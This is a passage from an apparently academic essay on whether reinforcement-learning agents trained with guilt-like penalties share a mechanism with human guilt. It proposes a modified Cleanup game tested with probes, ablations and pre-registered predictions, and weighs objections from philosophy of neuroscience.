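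New situations are a stricter test of mechanistic likeness if researchers write down their predictions in advance. A match they adjusted after seeing each result would be no better evidence than a reward weight tuned to reproduce a human rate of cooperation.

### Which rivals have to fail?

Studies of people already compare rival models, but the results are less decisive than they may seem. Gao and colleagues found that Fehr and Schmidt's model, which the 2018 penalties came from, explained how people divided money better than six alternatives. Gädeke and colleagues instead modelled people's happiness, and a model with the same two kinds of inequality as Fehr and Schmidt's did worse than one that depended on who had made the choice.

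| Model of happiness | Variation explained, first study | Variation explained, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 33% | 37% |
| "Guilt-envy" (being ahead and being behind) | 35% | 41% |
| Responsibility for the partner's result | 37% | 43% |

The differences are small. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the model based only on people's own rewards narrowly came first in the first study, and a simplified responsibility model came first in the second. The "guilt-envy" model came last of five in both. Neither study's results are enough to show whether people's guilt is a response to inequality.

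These comparisons also concern what people chose and felt. To support a claim about mechanism, the rival models must predict what happens inside the system and what happens when someone disables part of it.

### Testing a "guilty" agent in Cleanup

Suppose a researcher makes this claim about an agent trained with some form of guilt penalty: "After harming another player, the agent enters a state that lasts until it has made amends, and this state makes it clean the river for that player." This is guilt at the middle grain described earlier. Testing it takes a modified version of Cleanup in which an agent can harm someone and make it up to them:

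- The beam that agents use to clean also takes 2 from any player it hits, so accidents happen in the course of play.
- There are two rivers. One waters an orchard that only player A can enter, and the other waters an orchard that only player B can enter.
- The agent has an orchard that needs no cleaning, so it has no selfish need to clean.

During training, the river that serves each player changes between episodes, and colours show which river serves which player. The agent also needs a memory, because otherwise it would keep no record that its beam had hit someone. After training, the researchers freeze the network and run the tests.

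A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that estimates a quantity from a network's activity. Here the quantity is the agent's "debt" to A, which is 2 when the agent's beam has just hit A, 1 after the agent's cleaning has brought A an apple, and 0 after a second apple. The researchers fit the probe on some episodes and test it on others. The most important comparison is between two scenes in which everyone's running rewards are the same. A loses 2 to the agent's beam in the first scene and to another player's beam in the second, so the probe should give 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

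Researchers must also fit the same probes to an untrained network and to one trained with no social term in its reward. The 2018 agents observe everyone's running reward, so a probe could probably find who is behind in almost any network given those numbers. Finding this in the "guilty" agent is stronger evidence if the probes can't find it in the other networks.

The researchers ablate the activity that the probe uses, replacing it with values from scenes in which the agent harmed nobody. The agent should stop favouring A's river but still find its own apples and avoid walls. Removing unrelated activity of the same size should have much less effect. Conversely, the researchers can insert a debt of 2 when another player's beam hit A. The agent should then start cleaning for A as if it had been at fault.

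During training, any player that the agent harmed was poorer than the agent. In the changed situation, the agent accidentally reduces A's total from 10 to 8, while the agent has 6 and B has 2. Someone who felt guilty would help A, whom they had harmed, but an agent that dislikes being ahead would help B, because B has less than it does and A has more.

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
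|---|---|---|
| Probe | A debt only when the agent caused the loss | The same reading whoever caused it |
| Ablation | No more favouring A's river, but normal eating | No effect on cleaning, or a general collapse |
| Richer victim | More cleaning for A | More cleaning for B |
| Two players' beams hit A | Less cleaning for A than if the agent alone had hit it | As much cleaning as before |

The last row tests for a human pattern, so failing it would be evidence against a close likeness to people, but the agent could still have another form of guilt.

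The richer-victim test might not rule out that an agent cleans for A because it expects A to fine it. To check this, researchers should include training episodes in which a visible sign shows that A cannot fine anyone. If the agent stops cleaning for A when it sees the sign, it was probably avoiding punishment. If researchers also vary the distances to the waste, an agent that simply cleans the nearest waste will show no preference for A. They should repeat all the tests on networks from separate training runs, then have people play the same game, since the claim is about likeness to people.

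An agent with the 2018 penalty would probably fail the probe, because a penalty that ignores responsibility does little to make the network represent who caused a loss. An agent whose penalty depends on responsibility, or on what the other player expected, would be more likely to pass.

Mehta and Shah's penalty does depend on responsibility, but the design of their agents rules out guilt after a partner's loss, so no probe is needed to test for it. They describe each network as having two layers of 64 units and no memory, and as receiving only the numbers that describe the current choice. The network is therefore the same after its partner loses money as it would have been if the partner had won. It could still contain something like the anticipation of guilt, because it could learn to avoid lotteries that might hurt the partner, but it could not feel worse after a loss or try to make amends.

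Mehta and Shah report no probe or ablation, and the 2018 "guilt" experiments tested how agents behaved under different penalties, not which parts of their networks produced that behavior. Someone may have probed or ablated other networks trained in social dilemmas, but no such evidence supports the likeness claimed for these agents. Jiang and colleagues did disable units, but in a task where agents had no incentive to defect.

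### Is this too much to ask?

It may seem unfair to hold an agent to a standard that people have never had to meet. No experiment on people has met all five requirements, and people accept that a friend feels guilty without scanning the friend's brain.

A friend's human brain and upbringing make a shared mechanism likely even before we observe the friend's behavior. An agent in Cleanup has neither, so the evidence has to come from tests of the agent itself. This requirement applies only to claims of mechanistic likeness. A researcher can support the claim that agents and people take turns at the river by watching them.

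A stronger objection is that the standard depends on too narrow a view of explanation. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some good explanations in neuroscience don't fit Kaplan and Craver's account. These "minimal models" explain why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences don't matter. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) also warns that the original rule may be too restrictive for current computational neuroscience, because it seems to require a fairly direct match between parts. The paper describes a revised version of the rule that a deep network can satisfy as a model of the primate visual pathway.

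These are good reasons not to require a unit for every neuron, and the match through L, C and G doesn't require one. Ross's argument also suggests that people and agents might share an explanation without sharing a mechanism. Perhaps any learner that faces delayed social costs benefits from an early warning, whatever mechanism produces it. That would be a useful finding about the problem they both face, but it wouldn't show that they share a mechanism.

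The incomplete account of human guilt is a harder problem. No agent can pass the whole standard yet, because the human results needed for comparison don't exist. But agents can already fail parts of it, as Mehta and Shah's design does for guilt after the act, and researchers can report which requirements an agent has met. If human guilt turns out to be several mechanisms, an agent might share only one of them.
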